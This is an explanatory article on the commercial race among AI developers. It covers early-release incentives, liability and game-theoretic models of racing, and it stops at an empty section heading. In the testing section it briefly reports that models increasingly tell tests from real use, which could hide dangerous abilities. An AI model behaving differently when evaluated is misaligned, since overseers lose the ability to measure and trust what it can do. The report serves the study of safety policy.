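# The commercial AI race and what regulators fear from it

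## What is the commercial AI race, and who oversees it?

The commercial AI race is the competition among companies to build and release the most capable general-purpose AI models. These models can do many kinds of tasks, such as writing text, producing software or operating a computer, whereas most earlier AI programs did only one. People call it a race because the companies and their investors expect the first company with a stronger model to gain a lasting advantage. In late 2026 the leading companies are Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Meta, Elon Musk's AI company and several Chinese developers compete with them.

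Competition normally helps customers. *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) reports that OpenAI charged 20% less for GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November 2026, than for GPT-6 Astra. But regulators fear that the same pressure leads a company to release a model too early, before its staff have finished testing it or fixed the faults they found. Does competition cause early release, and if so, what should a regulator do? The second question is hard because a late release also keeps a useful product from the people it would help.

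### Why "arms race" is a metaphor

Writers on AI often use "arms race" to cover both the rivalry between companies and the rivalry between states. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), for instance, treats frontier laboratories and states as competitors in one contest. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) separates a military AI arms race between states from a corporate AI race between companies, but describes much the same problem in both. Each participant feels forced to build and deploy quickly to protect its position, and collectively they end up worse off.

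Scholars of international security use the term "arms race" more strictly. *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021) takes its definition from a 1979 article by Michael Wallace. In an arms race, two or more nations of roughly comparable strength raise their military spending abnormally fast because of their rivalry. Normal growth is about 4 to 5% a year after inflation; in an arms race it exceeds 10% and can reach 25%. Even military AI did not meet that definition at the time. One estimate put US defence spending on AI research and development at $5 billion in the 2020 fiscal year, about 0.7% of the defence budget. Those spending figures are old, but the definition still excludes companies, because they have no military budgets.

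The arms race metaphor obscures the fact that companies answer to governments, whereas no authority can order two rival states to stop. *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* illustrates this with financial markets. Trading programs that act within milliseconds have contributed to "flash crashes", in which prices shift suddenly and dramatically. A trader who slowed down alone would lose business to faster ones, so regulators introduced "circuit breakers", which halt trading for everybody when a price moves too quickly.

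Talk of an arms race is also a political argument. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) describes how US officials and AI firms invoke national security to oppose regulation. Rivalry with China affects the rules for companies mainly through this argument.

In *The AI Race Isn't Real*, the law professors Arbel and Tokson (2026) object to the word "race". They point out that AI competition has no finish line and that knowledge leaks quickly from leaders to followers. Google published the transformer, the design behind most current models, in 2017, and OpenAI used it to overtake Google. When OpenAI released o1, its first model trained to reason at length before answering, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a comparable one four months later. Arbel and Tokson mainly dispute the idea of a race with China, but this argument also applies to companies. They concede that there are strong arguments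 on both sides about whether a lasting commercial lead is possible. Even if it isn't, companies that believe it is will hurry just as much.

### From training to release

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time, and it loses that status as newer generations surpass it. Companies that build such models are called frontier developers. Developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment for policymakers by more than 100 independent experts.

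That assessment divides the work into stages, which overlap in practice. Developers first collect and clean very large amounts of text, images and other data. In pre-training, which takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, the model learns general patterns from this data. In post-training, developers refine the model by showing it good examples, rewarding the answers they want and penalising those they don't. They alternate this with tests until the model meets their specifications. Next they build it into a usable system by adding things like a chat interface, web access and filters that block harmful requests. ChatGPT is such a system, and GPT-5 is one of the models that have run inside it. Developers then deploy the model, which means putting it into use by customers or the public, and afterwards monitor and update it.

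Safety testing therefore happens at more than one stage. Some of it takes place during post-training, but the tests people argue about when they debate early release mostly come later, when the model works and the developer checks whether it could, say, help a novice make a biological weapon or find software flaws that an attacker could exploit. Many developers publish a safety framework, a policy that sets out which tests and safeguards a model needs before further development or release. Twelve companies published or updated one in 2025. Delay costs the most at this later stage, because the company has already paid for the training and earns nothing from the model until customers can buy it.

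More testing time would not reveal every risk. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an "evaluation gap", meaning that test results before deployment do not reliably predict how useful or risky a model will be in the world. Models have also become more likely to distinguish tests from real use, which could let a dangerous ability go unnoticed. A developer can therefore always say that some faults will only appear after release, and sometimes this will be true. But some releases are hard to undo. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, anyone can download them and they cannot be recalled.

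Developers often use a model inside the company, called internal use, before releasing it to the public. Outsiders know little about how developers test or safeguard the model during this period, and a rule that applies only at public release would not cover it.

### From ChatGPT to late 2026

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and more than a million people used it in the first five days. Larger companies had similar technology but had been slower to offer it. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Big Tech was moving cautiously on AI. Then came ChatGPT* (2023) recounts that Meta had released a chatbot called Blenderbot three months earlier to little interest. "The reason it was boring was because it was made safe," said Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist. Google had let the public try only a limited version of its own language model, LaMDA.

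Within two months, Google had declared a "code red" over launching AI products and proposed a "green lane" to shorten its reviews of possible harm, the newspaper reported, citing the New York Times. Meta employees circulated memos urging faster approval. These companies' earlier caution had business reasons as well as safety ones. Google staff told the newspaper that fear of bad publicity had kept products back, and a chatbot giving one direct answer threatened both the space for search advertisements and the company's legal position. Timnit Gebru, who had helped lead Google's Ethical AI team until the company fired her, thought that Google had lacked a strong enough business reason to risk its reputation, a reason that ChatGPT then provided.

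On 6 February 2023, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, announced a chatbot named Bard, at first for trusted testers only (Pichai, 2023, *An important next step on our AI journey*). A day later Microsoft, which had invested billions in OpenAI, put OpenAI's technology into its Bing search engine. Mollman (2023) reported in Fortune that the speed of Microsoft's move surprised Google. Google opened Bard to the public about six weeks after the Bing launch.

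Google and Microsoft both went ahead with their chatbots over objections from their own staff. In March 2023, two Google employees who reviewed AI products tried to stop the launch because they believed the chatbot made inaccurate and dangerous statements. Ethicists and other employees at Microsoft had put similar worries in writing around May 2022, according to *In AI race, Microsoft and Google choose speed over caution*, a New York Times article reprinted by Communications Today. This is good evidence that hurried companies overrode internal warnings, but weaker evidence that they did so because of the rivalry. The Microsoft warnings came half a year before ChatGPT appeared, so the company was already planning a chatbot that worried its ethicists before the public contest began.

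On 22 March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation concerned with threats to humanity's survival, published an open letter. *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) asked all laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. It called for the pause to be public and verifiable and to include "all key actors", and for governments to impose a moratorium if the companies could not arrange the pause quickly. During the pause, laboratories and independent experts would write and adopt shared safety protocols, which outside experts would audit and oversee. The institute's *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter* (2023) clarified that the request did not cover AI research in general or products already on the market.

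The letter eventually gathered 31,810 signatures. The early signatories listed by The Decoder, a technology news site, included Elon Musk, Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, and three researchers from Google's sister company DeepMind. No pause followed, and Musk announced a new AI company, xAI, that July. The demand that every key actor take part was sensible, since a laboratory that stopped alone would fall behind its competitors, but it also let each laboratory cite the others as a reason to continue.

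By late 2026 the race had become close and fast. On 27 October Artificial Analysis (2026) published a new version of its index, which combines nine tests of knowledge work, coding, science and general ability. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 led with 58 points, followed by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with 57. The two companies held the first five places. Google's best model scored 50, and Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot AI scored 46. Three weeks later Anthropic's newer Claude Fable 5.2 was first, GPT-6.2 Astra was second, and a Google model scored 60.

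The ranking also depends on who measures it. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra scored two points above Claude Fable 5.1 on the research organisation Epoch AI's index. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, rank GPT-6.2 Astra first on their own set of tasks, ahead of Claude Fable 5.2. Such small, short leads are consistent with Arbel and Tokson's doubts about a lasting advantage.

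Public rankings leave out models that companies have not released. Axios' *Musk and Zuck make AI comebacks* (2026) reported in August that Musk's company and Meta had recovered ground, but that the leading laboratories were holding back even stronger systems, some of which they considered too sensitive for the public.

### Externalities, first-mover advantage and the race to the bottom

In economics, an externality is a harm or benefit that falls on people other than the company whose decision causes it. For example, if criminals use a newly released AI model to break into a hospital's computers, the hospital and its patients suffer most of the harm.

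First-mover advantage is the extra profit or market share a company gains by releasing a product first. A chatbot company that launches early can use its users' ratings to improve the product before rivals have any users to learn from. Noam Shazeer, a founder of the chatbot company Character.AI, told The Philadelphia Inquirer that engagement rose by more than 30% the first time the company applied user feedback.

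In a race to the bottom, each rival reduces its safety effort because the others do, though all would prefer that none did. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes the standard case, in which one company cuts its safety testing to deploy sooner, the others cut theirs to keep up, and all end up in about the same relative positions with less testing done. The phrase predates AI and first described governments that loosened their rules to attract business. That separate problem, called regulatory competition, can also arise over AI.

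A company with no rivals would still have a reason to test too little, because outsiders would bear part of the harm. A careless release is therefore not enough to show that competition was the cause. That requires evidence that the company would have waited longer if its rivals had been further behind.

Companies also have selfish reasons to be careful. Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay in less than a day in 2016 after users had coaxed it into racist statements, and Meta took down its AI tool Galactica after three days in November 2022. Experts worry that such embarrassments don't outweigh the rewards of speed. One participant in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 experts' judgements, had seen the same behaviour in the car and chemical industries and expected stronger pressure in AI, where the winner might take everything.

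### Who can intervene

No single regulator oversees the race. Several kinds of authority each hold some of the necessary powers, most of which they were given for other purposes.

Legislators have the broadest powers. They can require tests before release, make developers report accidents, decide who pays for harm, or create a new agency, as the signatories of the 2023 letter wanted. But they are slow, and a law that takes two years to pass may describe models that are no longer in use.

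Competition authorities include the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and the Justice Department in the United States, the European Commission, and the Competition and Markets Authority in Britain. They can challenge mergers, act against a dominant company that shuts out rivals, and pursue competitors that make unlawful agreements with one another. Because their task is to protect competition, they might investigate rivals who agreed to delay their models, even if competition is the source of the danger.

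Consumer protection agencies deal with deceptive or unfair treatment of customers. If a company advertises a safeguard that it doesn't have, an agency can investigate and seek penalties or a binding settlement. The FTC also does this work. These agencies usually act after the harm has occurred, though a settlement can affect later launches. In 2023, compliance experts at Meta were still checking products against a 2011 agreement with the FTC on user data.

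Financial supervisors oversee investment and lending, but they do not judge whether an AI model is safe to release. The US Securities and Exchange Commission can punish a company for misleading its investors, including about the risks of its products, and banking supervisors can ask whether lenders are too exposed to one industry.

That judgement requires technical bodies such as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in the United States and the AI Security Institute in Britain. Their staff test models for dangerous abilities and develop better ways of testing. Both started out relying on voluntary access from developers, and a tester in that position can warn about a model but cannot block its release. Legally binding pre-release review requires a legislature to grant that power.

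Regulators also have to decide when to act, a problem the *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls the "evidence dilemma". Models change faster than anyone can gather evidence of their effects. Officials who act early may impose ineffective or even harmful rules, while those who wait for conclusive evidence may leave the public exposed to harm.

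## Why would a company release a model before it thinks the model is ready?

A company will release a model before testing is finished if it expects to lose more by coming second than by selling a flawed product. A flawed model can drive away customers, bring lawsuits and end in a humiliating withdrawal, as happened with Microsoft's Tay and Meta's Galactica. The loss from coming second depends on the size of the first-mover advantage, which in AI comes mainly from user data, from models that help to build their successors, and from the difficulty customers have in switching.

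### What the first company gains

A company can gain from releasing an unfinished model because early users will find faults that its own staff would take months to find. Besides ratings, users supply questions and corrections that reveal where the model fails, especially on unusual requests that no tester thought of. Fixing these failures attracts more users, who supply more material. However, according to *Market Power in Artificial Intelligence* (Gans, 2024), whether data brings lasting market power depends largely on whether companies can trade it. A company that releases its model later loses less if it can buy similar data.

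The second advantage comes from using AI to do AI research. A developer whose internal models are better than its rivals' can write and test the next model faster and extend its lead. Google announced in 2024 that AI produced more than a quarter of its new code. But a company can get this benefit without releasing the model, so it is a stronger reason to build models quickly than to release them quickly.

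Switching costs start to build only once a model is released. A business that builds a product on one company's model writes instructions for it, connects it to its own data and works out how to catch its typical mistakes. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (2025) describes how some of this know-how doesn't carry over to another model, so a business that switches has to redo part of the work. Consumers face a similar obstacle when an assistant has stored their habits and preferences.

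Early users of a chatbot tend to stay with it. In *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), a survey of people who use AI chatbots, 56.1% of ChatGPT's users had used it for more than 18 months, and its strong position owed more to early adoption than to higher satisfaction. That part of the survey covered only 139 people. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) cites data from OpenRouter, a marketplace where customers can switch models with little technical effort. Between May and September 2025, closed models, whose weights the developers keep private, handled about 80% of the text there, even though they cost several times as much as open models that reached about 90% of their performance. Some of those customers were probably paying more to avoid the trouble of switching, but others may have needed the better performance.

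*State of AI* (2026), a larger study of OpenRouter, grouped users by the month in which they first tried a model. Most groups shrank quickly, but about 40% of those who began with Claude 4 Sonnet in May 2025 or Gemini 2.5 Pro in June 2025 were still active in the fifth month, a much higher share than among later starters. The study attributes this to these models being the first to do some job well enough, which led customers to build their systems around them. The retention figures can't confirm this explanation. Even if it is right, it is a poor argument for releasing an unready model, because customers won't build on a model until it can do the job.

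There is also evidence that leads are short. The OECD's *Artificial Intelligence markets*, a policy brief from an economic organisation of mostly wealthy countries, tracks which developers offer the best performance at a given price. The number of these developers rose from two to eight in three years, and a model typically keeps its place for only a few months. Short leads make delay expensive. If a model can sell at a good price for only six months, two extra months of testing may cost the company a third of those sales.

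### A race in which safety costs speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) is the best-known formal account of this pressure, and it predates the commercial race by almost a decade. It models several teams trying to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability, *c*, and chooses a level of safety, *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest score, *c* − *s*, wins. Its project then succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise ends in disaster.

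A success is worth 1 to the team that achieves it and 1 − *e* to the others, where *e* is the enmity between teams. A disaster is worth 0 to everyone. At *e* = 0, teams don't mind who wins, and at *e* = 1, a rival's success is as bad for them as a disaster. Teams' capabilities vary at random between 0 and a maximum, *µ*. When *µ* is large, capability mostly decides the race, and when it is small, a team can overtake the others by cutting precautions.

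Suppose first that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If one of *n* teams lowers its safety level *s* by a small amount, its chance of winning rises by that amount divided by *µ*, the range of skill. Winning instead of losing to a rival is worth *s* × *e*, where *e* is the enmity between teams. But the team already had a 1/*n* chance of winning, and in that case it now runs a slightly higher risk of disaster. The gain and the loss balance at *s* = *µ*/(*en*), or at complete safety if that figure exceeds 1. No team can then do better by changing only its own choice, which is called a Nash equilibrium. More enmity lowers safety and a wider range of skill raises it, while adding teams makes things worse in most versions of the model.

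Surprisingly, the risk of disaster can rise when teams know more about the teams' capabilities. For two teams with full enmity and a capability range of 2, the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues give no risk if neither team knows any capability, 33% if each knows only its own, and 42% if both capabilities are public. A team that knows it is weak cuts precautions to make up for it. When capabilities are public, the danger comes from close races, because a leader with a rival just behind can't take many precautions without risking its lead.

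In this model, the risk is always lowest when teams know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own. But it is sometimes safer for teams to know everyone's capability than only their own. With enmity of 0.5 and a capability range of 0.5, the risk is 50% when teams know nothing, 67% when they know everyone's capability and 78% when they know only their own. So the model gives no general argument for keeping capabilities secret from other teams. Armstrong and colleagues also warn that secrecy can damage the trust teams would need to agree on anything.

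Today's frontier developers are somewhere between the private and public cases. Benchmark rankings show how close their released models are, but each company knows much more about its own unreleased models than about anyone else's. A larger difference is that Armstrong and colleagues give the whole prize to a single winner, whereas a company that comes second in a product market still sells its product. The teams in their model also suffer fully from any disaster they cause, so the race to the bottom doesn't depend on anyone ignoring harm to outsiders. A company that could ignore some of that harm would have even less reason to be careful.

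*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* tested whether people cut safety because a rival is close or ahead. Volunteers raced against each other in pairs. In each round they chose a safe option, which moved them one step forward, or an unsafe one, which moved them one and a half steps and paid more immediately. Each unsafe choice also raised the player's own chance of a setback if they won or tied the race, up to 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group.

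The researchers had predicted that people would play more safely when the maximum risk was higher, but they found no significant difference between the 60% and 90% groups. A player's general attitude to risk didn't predict unsafe choices either. The clearest predictor was the rival's last move, as players were more likely to choose the unsafe option just after their rival had done so. Falling behind also seemed to encourage unsafe choices, but that result was statistically significant in only one of the two fullest analyses. The researchers looked for these patterns after their original predictions had failed, and they studied volunteers in a short game rather than company boards. The results are a reason to take fear of a rival seriously, but they don't measure how strongly it affects an AI company.

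### Two firms, two periods and an imperfect test

In *AI Safety and Competition*, Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026) model the decision to release. Two firms each have a new AI technology that is either safe or unsafe, and at the start nobody knows which. Each firm can release in the first period, release in the second, or never release. A safe technology earns a profit of 1 per period for a firm that has the market to itself, and gives consumers a benefit of *C*. An unsafe one causes a catastrophe that costs society *D*. The firm pays only part of that cost, its liability *L*.

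A firm that waits can spend the first period testing. The test never flags a safe technology as unsafe, but it detects an unsafe one only some of the time. Releasing the technology shows for certain whether it is safe. If it isn't, the firm withdraws it at the end of the period and it does no more harm. Release is therefore a more reliable test than any the firm can run in private, but the public suffers much of the harm if the technology is unsafe.

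The firms' risks are correlated because AI companies use similar methods, so if one company's technology is unsafe, the other's is more likely to be unsafe too. The firms also compete for a first-mover advantage. If they release together, they split the market equally, but a firm that releases a safe technology first keeps more than half of the market after its rival arrives.

#### The right liability for a single firm

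A firm with no rival may also release too early. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) divides the pressure to race into impatience, harm that falls on others, and the contest itself. Only the contest requires a competitor, so Choi and colleagues begin with one firm and ask what liability would lead it to make the same choice society would.

The firm weighs a profit of 1 against a liability of *L*. Society weighs a total benefit of 1 + *C* against harm of *D*. The two will always reach the same decision if the ratios are equal, which requires

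*L* = *D*/(1 + *C*).

For example, suppose consumers gain three times as much as the firm does, so that *C* = 3, and a catastrophe would cost 40. The right liability is 10, a quarter of the harm, because the firm receives only a quarter of the benefit. If the firm had to pay 40, it would hold back some products that society would be better off having. If it had to pay only 5, it would release some that society would want it to test further or abandon. The right liability grows in proportion to the possible harm.

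#### What the rival changes

Choi and colleagues then add the second firm. They focus on cases where the expected liability from a first-period release exceeds the expected profit in that period, which is a reasonable definition of a product that isn't ready.

If testing were perfect, firms would learn nothing from a release that they couldn't learn from a test, so together they would earn most by waiting. But each firm also considers the market share it could gain by releasing first. That extra share is valuable only if both technologies turn out to be safe, since otherwise the firms won't compete in the second period. The expected gain from releasing first is the probability that both are safe, multiplied by the extra market share and by the weight the firm gives to the future.

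As an invented example, suppose each technology has a 55% chance of being unsafe, the liability is 1 and the two periods count equally. A firm that releases alone in the first period expects to lose 0.10. If the correlation between the two technologies' safety is a moderate 0.5, the chance that both are safe is about 33%.

If the first mover keeps 85% of the market, going first brings an expected gain of 0.11. That is more than the loss from releasing early, so each firm releases early whatever the other does, and both end up worse off than if they had waited. If the first mover keeps only 60%, the gain is 0.03 and both firms wait.

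At 70% the gain is about 0.07, and each firm's best choice depends on what the other does. A firm that releases alone expects to lose 0.10, which is more than the gain. If both release, they share the market and the expected loss, so each loses only 0.05. So a firm that expects its rival to release does better by releasing too. Choi and colleagues call this a race to the bottom driven by fear of missing out. Both firms would prefer to wait, and each would if it were sure the other would too.

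Correlation between the two risks makes the firms more likely to succeed together. If the risks were unrelated, the chance that both technologies were safe would fall to about 20%. The gain from keeping 70% of the market would then be only 0.04, and both firms would wait. Companies that build their models in similar ways therefore have more reason to rush than companies that take different approaches.

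#### When competition delays release

Competition can also delay a release, because real tests miss things. If a firm's test is poor and its technology closely resembles its rival's, it can let the rival release first and see what happens. When both firms reason like this, one or neither may release in the first period, even though they would earn more in total if both did. Choi and colleagues call this insufficient entry.

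Better testing therefore doesn't steadily reduce the danger of a race. A good test makes waiting more attractive to the two firms together, but it also leaves each with little to learn from watching the other, which removes one reason to hold back. In the extreme case where the two technologies are either both safe or both unsafe, a race to the bottom arises only if testing is fairly precise.

Choi and colleagues map the outcomes for a liability of 1 and two equally important periods. Suppose the first mover keeps three quarters of the market. Their formulas then give three regimes:

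| Chance that a technology is unsafe | What competition can cause |
|---|---|
| 50% to 60% | A race to the bottom: both release early, though waiting would earn them more |
| 60% to about 73% | Insufficient entry: too few release early, though they would earn more if both did |
| Above about 73% | No distortion: both wait, as they would if they coordinated |

Whether the distortion occurs within a range depends on the quality of the tests and on the correlation. The map also assumes that when two outcomes are stable, the firms settle on the one that is better for both. If they don't, fear of missing out can cause a race in the middle range too.

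These percentages are high because the liability is only as large as one period's profit, and they are not estimates of how dangerous real models are. With a liability ten times the profit, an early release would lose money on average once the risk passed about 9%. The order of the regimes is more informative. Competition causes a race when the risk is moderate, while firms hold back technologies they think are very likely to fail. That is reassuring only if the firms judge the risk correctly and would pay for a fair share of the harm.

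When a catastrophe would be extremely damaging and the two periods matter about equally, society is also best off if neither firm releases early. Setting liability by the formula then aligns the firms' joint interest with society's. But each firm still wants to get ahead of the other, so the correct liability for a single firm may be too low to stop two competing firms from racing.

### A release game in numbers

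A simpler game, which we made up for illustration, shows how liability changes the decision. Its payoffs are not estimates for any company. If both firms wait, each earns 50. If one releases early, it earns 70 and the other earns 25. If both release early, each earns 50. A firm that releases early then subtracts its expected liability, *L*, from its earnings.

| Expected liability | If the rival waits | If the rival releases early | Stable outcome |
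|---|---|---|---|
| *L* = 15 | Release for 55, or wait for 50 | Release for 35, or wait for 25 | Both release and earn 35 each |
| *L* = 22 | Release for 48, or wait for 50 | Release for 28, or wait for 25 | Both wait and earn 50 each, or both release and earn 28 each |
| *L* = 30 | Release for 40, or wait for 50 | Release for 20, or wait for 25 | Both wait and earn 50 each |

At *L* = 15, each firm does better by releasing, whatever its rival does. But when both release at the same time, neither gains market share, and each earns 15 less than if both had waited. A promise to wait wouldn't solve the problem by itself, since a firm that broke it would earn 55 instead of 50.

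At *L* = 22, a firm prefers to wait if its rival waits and to release early if its rival does. When it is unsure, it should release early if it thinks the chance of an early release by the rival is above 40%, and wait if the chance is lower. A rumour about a competitor's launch date could therefore set off two early releases, even though neither product had become any safer. If each firm could believably assure the other that it would wait, that would be enough to keep both waiting. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) examines when rival firms could sustain such restraint without government help.

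At *L* = 30, both firms wait without any agreement. Both release if *L* is below 20, which is what a firm gains by going first (70 − 50), and both wait if *L* is above 25, which is what a firm loses by being late (50 − 25). Between 20 and 25, fear of missing out decides whether they release. The gap between the thresholds exists here because the late firm loses slightly more than the early firm gains. In the perfect-testing case of Choi and colleagues, it exists because firms that release together share the expected loss.

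The first two cases are hard to tell apart from the outside. Google's "code red" after the launch of ChatGPT would fit a company that wanted to release no matter what its rivals did, or one that hurried only because it expected to be left behind. The remedies differ, though, because an assurance that rivals will also wait would work only in the second case.

The table also omits everyone except the two firms. If an early release causes expected harm of 40 and the firm pays 15, other people bear the remaining 25. A legislature could raise the liability until both firms wait, but when tests are imperfect, very high liability can also discourage a firm from releasing a product that has passed them and would probably do more good than harm. No court can collect more than a company owns, which limits how far liability can deter a catastrophe.

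### What the result depends on

The outcome of the game depends most on the assumption that the late firm earns 25. If customers can switch easily and a better product soon wins them back, the late firm might earn 45 and the early one 55. Any liability above 5 would then make both wait. The short leads that the OECD observed support this version, though the loyalty of ChatGPT's early users is evidence against it. Releasing first may bring a large advantage in some parts of the market and a small one in others.

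The firms in these models are also identical. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that real companies differ in how seriously they take safety, and they leave out how much each firm spends on making its product safer. In an extension, they let competition push down prices as well as divide the market. Price competition makes an ordinary race to the bottom possible under a wider range of conditions, because it lowers the joint reward for early release more than it lowers each firm's reward for going first. It has a mixed effect on races driven by fear of missing out.

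Treating the choice as release or wait is another simplification, because a company can give a model to selected customers first. *The Oracle's Gambit* (2026) analyses this option for models that can find flaws in software. Defenders have to write and test a repair, whereas attackers need only a working attack, so giving both sides the same model at the same time helps the attackers more. A head start for defenders can offset that advantage. Early access for defenders was the developer's best choice in 80 to 95% of the paper's simulated cases. The inputs were estimates elicited from language models, so the percentage is weak evidence of how often real companies would choose it. Still, staged access could weaken the pressure to rush, because a company can start earning from a model, and show that it has one, before opening it to everybody.

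#### If a release can be reversed

The ability to withdraw a faulty model limits the harm, but it also makes early release more attractive. In Choi and colleagues' model, a single firm might face a 20% chance that its technology is unsafe, a liability of 5, and a test that catches 60% of unsafe technologies. If the firm can withdraw a failed product after one period, it earns an average of 0.6 over two periods by releasing at once and 0.4 by testing first. If it can't withdraw the product and pays for the harm in both periods, it would lose 0.4 on average by releasing at once, so it tests first.

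The same thing can happen between rivals. In the release game, suppose a quick withdrawal would cut the expected liability from 30 to 15. Each release would do less damage, but both firms would now release early instead of waiting, so the total harm could go up or down.

A company can switch off a chatbot that runs on its own computers, although it can't undo a theft that someone has already committed with the chatbot's help. Once it publishes a model's weights, it can't recall them. A company that expected to pay for the consequences would therefore test an open model for longer than a closed one. It wouldn't have that reason to test longer if it expected to pay nothing once other people were running the model.

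#### If customers reward safety

A reputation for safety discourages early release if customers prefer a company that has tested for longer. Suppose that in the release game this preference shifts 15 of profit from the early firm to the late one, so that before liability the early firm earns 55 and the late one 40. At a liability of *L* = 15, a firm that released alone would earn 40, less than the 50 it would earn if both waited. If its rival had already released, it would earn 35 by following and 40 by waiting. Both firms would therefore wait, whereas without this preference they raced at the same liability.

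Competition rewards safety only if customers care about it and can recognise it. The OECD expects security and safety concerns to become a growing obstacle to AI adoption, which suggests that businesses do care. Recognising safety is harder, because buyers can see a product's features and price but usually not how carefully the company tested it.

Reputation can also favour the company that releases first. Choi and colleagues note that the early firm's larger market share can partly reflect a premium for proven safety, because its product has been in use for some time without a catastrophe, while the late firm's has only passed a test. If customers trust a record of use more than longer testing, a company that wants to be known for safety has another reason to release early.

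## Does having more competitors make AI less safe?

Choi and colleagues' two-firm game illustrates that two rivals can be enough to cause an early release. Governments can influence the number of frontier developers by blocking a merger or subsidising a newcomer. Competition authorities usually prefer more rivals to fewer. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) sets out their reasoning that competition is the best way to allocate resources efficiently in a market economy.

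This reasoning leaves out accidents that harm everyone. Authorities in Portugal, France, Britain and Japan have published reports on competition in foundation models, the large general-purpose models that other products build on. According to Choi and colleagues, none of these reports systematically examined how competition affects safety. The authorities may consider safety outside their remit, or they may want to lower barriers to entry so that their own countries keep up.

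### Dividing resources among more firms

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can perform a wide range of cognitive tasks at least as well as people. Each firm divides scarce resources, such as computing power, between speed, which improves its chance of building AGI first, and safety work, which makes AGI less likely to cause a catastrophe. A catastrophe would harm every firm, not just the winner.

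When more firms share the same total resources, a larger part of the total goes to speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to end in catastrophe. Each firm expects to gain from the arrival of AGI, even though it doesn't know who will win, until the number of firms passes a critical level. Beyond that level, each firm expects to lose, but they all race anyway. Dziuda told UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where two of the three economists work, that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it took part, so it may as well try to win.

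Suppose, for illustration, that safe AGI is worth 1 to the winner and nothing to the others, and that every firm loses 1 if there is a catastrophe. The chance of catastrophe is half the share of its resources that the winner spends on speed, so a winner that spends everything on speed has a 50% chance of causing one. Suppose also that resources are plentiful and AGI is close.

With two firms, each does best by spending 40% on speed if the other does the same. The chance of catastrophe is then 20%, and each firm has a 40% chance of winning safely, so it expects to gain 0.40 − 0.20 = 0.20. With five firms, each spends about 57% on speed and the chance of catastrophe rises to 29%. Each firm has only a 14% chance of winning safely and expects to lose about 0.14. But a firm that dropped out would expect to lose 0.29, because the other four would keep racing.

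In the model of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but it lowers the risk of catastrophe when there are fewer firms than the critical number and raises it when there are more. In the invented example, if resources are so scarce that AGI is very far off, firms spend half of them on speed however many rivals they have, and the risk is 25%. Plentiful resources reduce the risk to 20% with two firms, increase it to 29% with five, and leave it unchanged with three, the critical number.

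A firm decides how much to spend on speed by comparing a win now with what it can expect if the race continues. More resources mean somebody wins sooner. With few firms, an early finish is good on average even for a firm that may lose, so each firm has less need to win and can spend a larger share on safety. With many firms, an early finish is bad for a firm on average and good only if that firm wins, so it spends more on speed.

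Limiting computing power, a widely proposed safety measure, could therefore backfire in an industry with few developers. Dziuda suggested to UChicago Harris that governments might both limit the number of competitors and support those that remain. The three economists also see a case for a public AGI project that puts safety first, because private firms would respond by becoming more cautious.

The model could also explain why some company leaders warn about AI and ask for regulation while spending billions on the race. A rule that binds every firm removes the pressure on each one to cut safety, so a firm can want the rule for selfish reasons.

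### Why two rivals might be the worst number

*Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025), published a year earlier by one of the three economists, presents a model with nearly the opposite result. In that model, a single developer is safer than two, but each additional developer after the second makes the outcome safer or leaves it unchanged.

In this model, each developer chooses how tightly to restrict its technology. Looser restrictions make the technology stronger, which improves the developer's chance of winning, but past some unknown point they cause a catastrophe for everyone. Only the loosest developer's choice affects the risk. Polborn's numerical example assumes that the benefit of winning is a tenth as large as the harm from a catastrophe. It also assumes that a small advantage matters a lot, so that a developer with 10% stronger technology than its only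 rival has 17 to 1 odds of winning. Under these assumptions, the chance of catastrophe falls from 42% with two developers to 32% with five and 21% with ten.

More competitors make AI safer because each developer is less likely to win the contest by slightly loosening its restrictions. The developer's own loss in a catastrophe stays almost the same, since "dead is dead", as Polborn puts it, however many others die too. With ordinary pollution, by contrast, each factory suffers a smaller share of the damage it causes as the number of factories grows.

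The percentages describe the best outcome the developers can sustain. There is always a worse one, in which each developer drops all restrictions because it expects the others to do the same.

The two models disagree mainly because they treat a newcomer differently. In the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, adding firms leaves each with a smaller share of a fixed pool of resources. In Polborn's model, a newcomer takes nothing from the others and adds no separate danger, since all developers face the same unknown threshold. Assuming a shared threshold would be reasonable if every developer used the same methods and the only question were how far those methods could safely go. If each developer could also have its own accident, through a badly run test or a stolen model, every newcomer would add some risk.

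Researchers agree more about the step from one developer to two. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) also finds that two rivals push a dangerous technology at least as far as a monopolist would.

### A prize and a shared hazard

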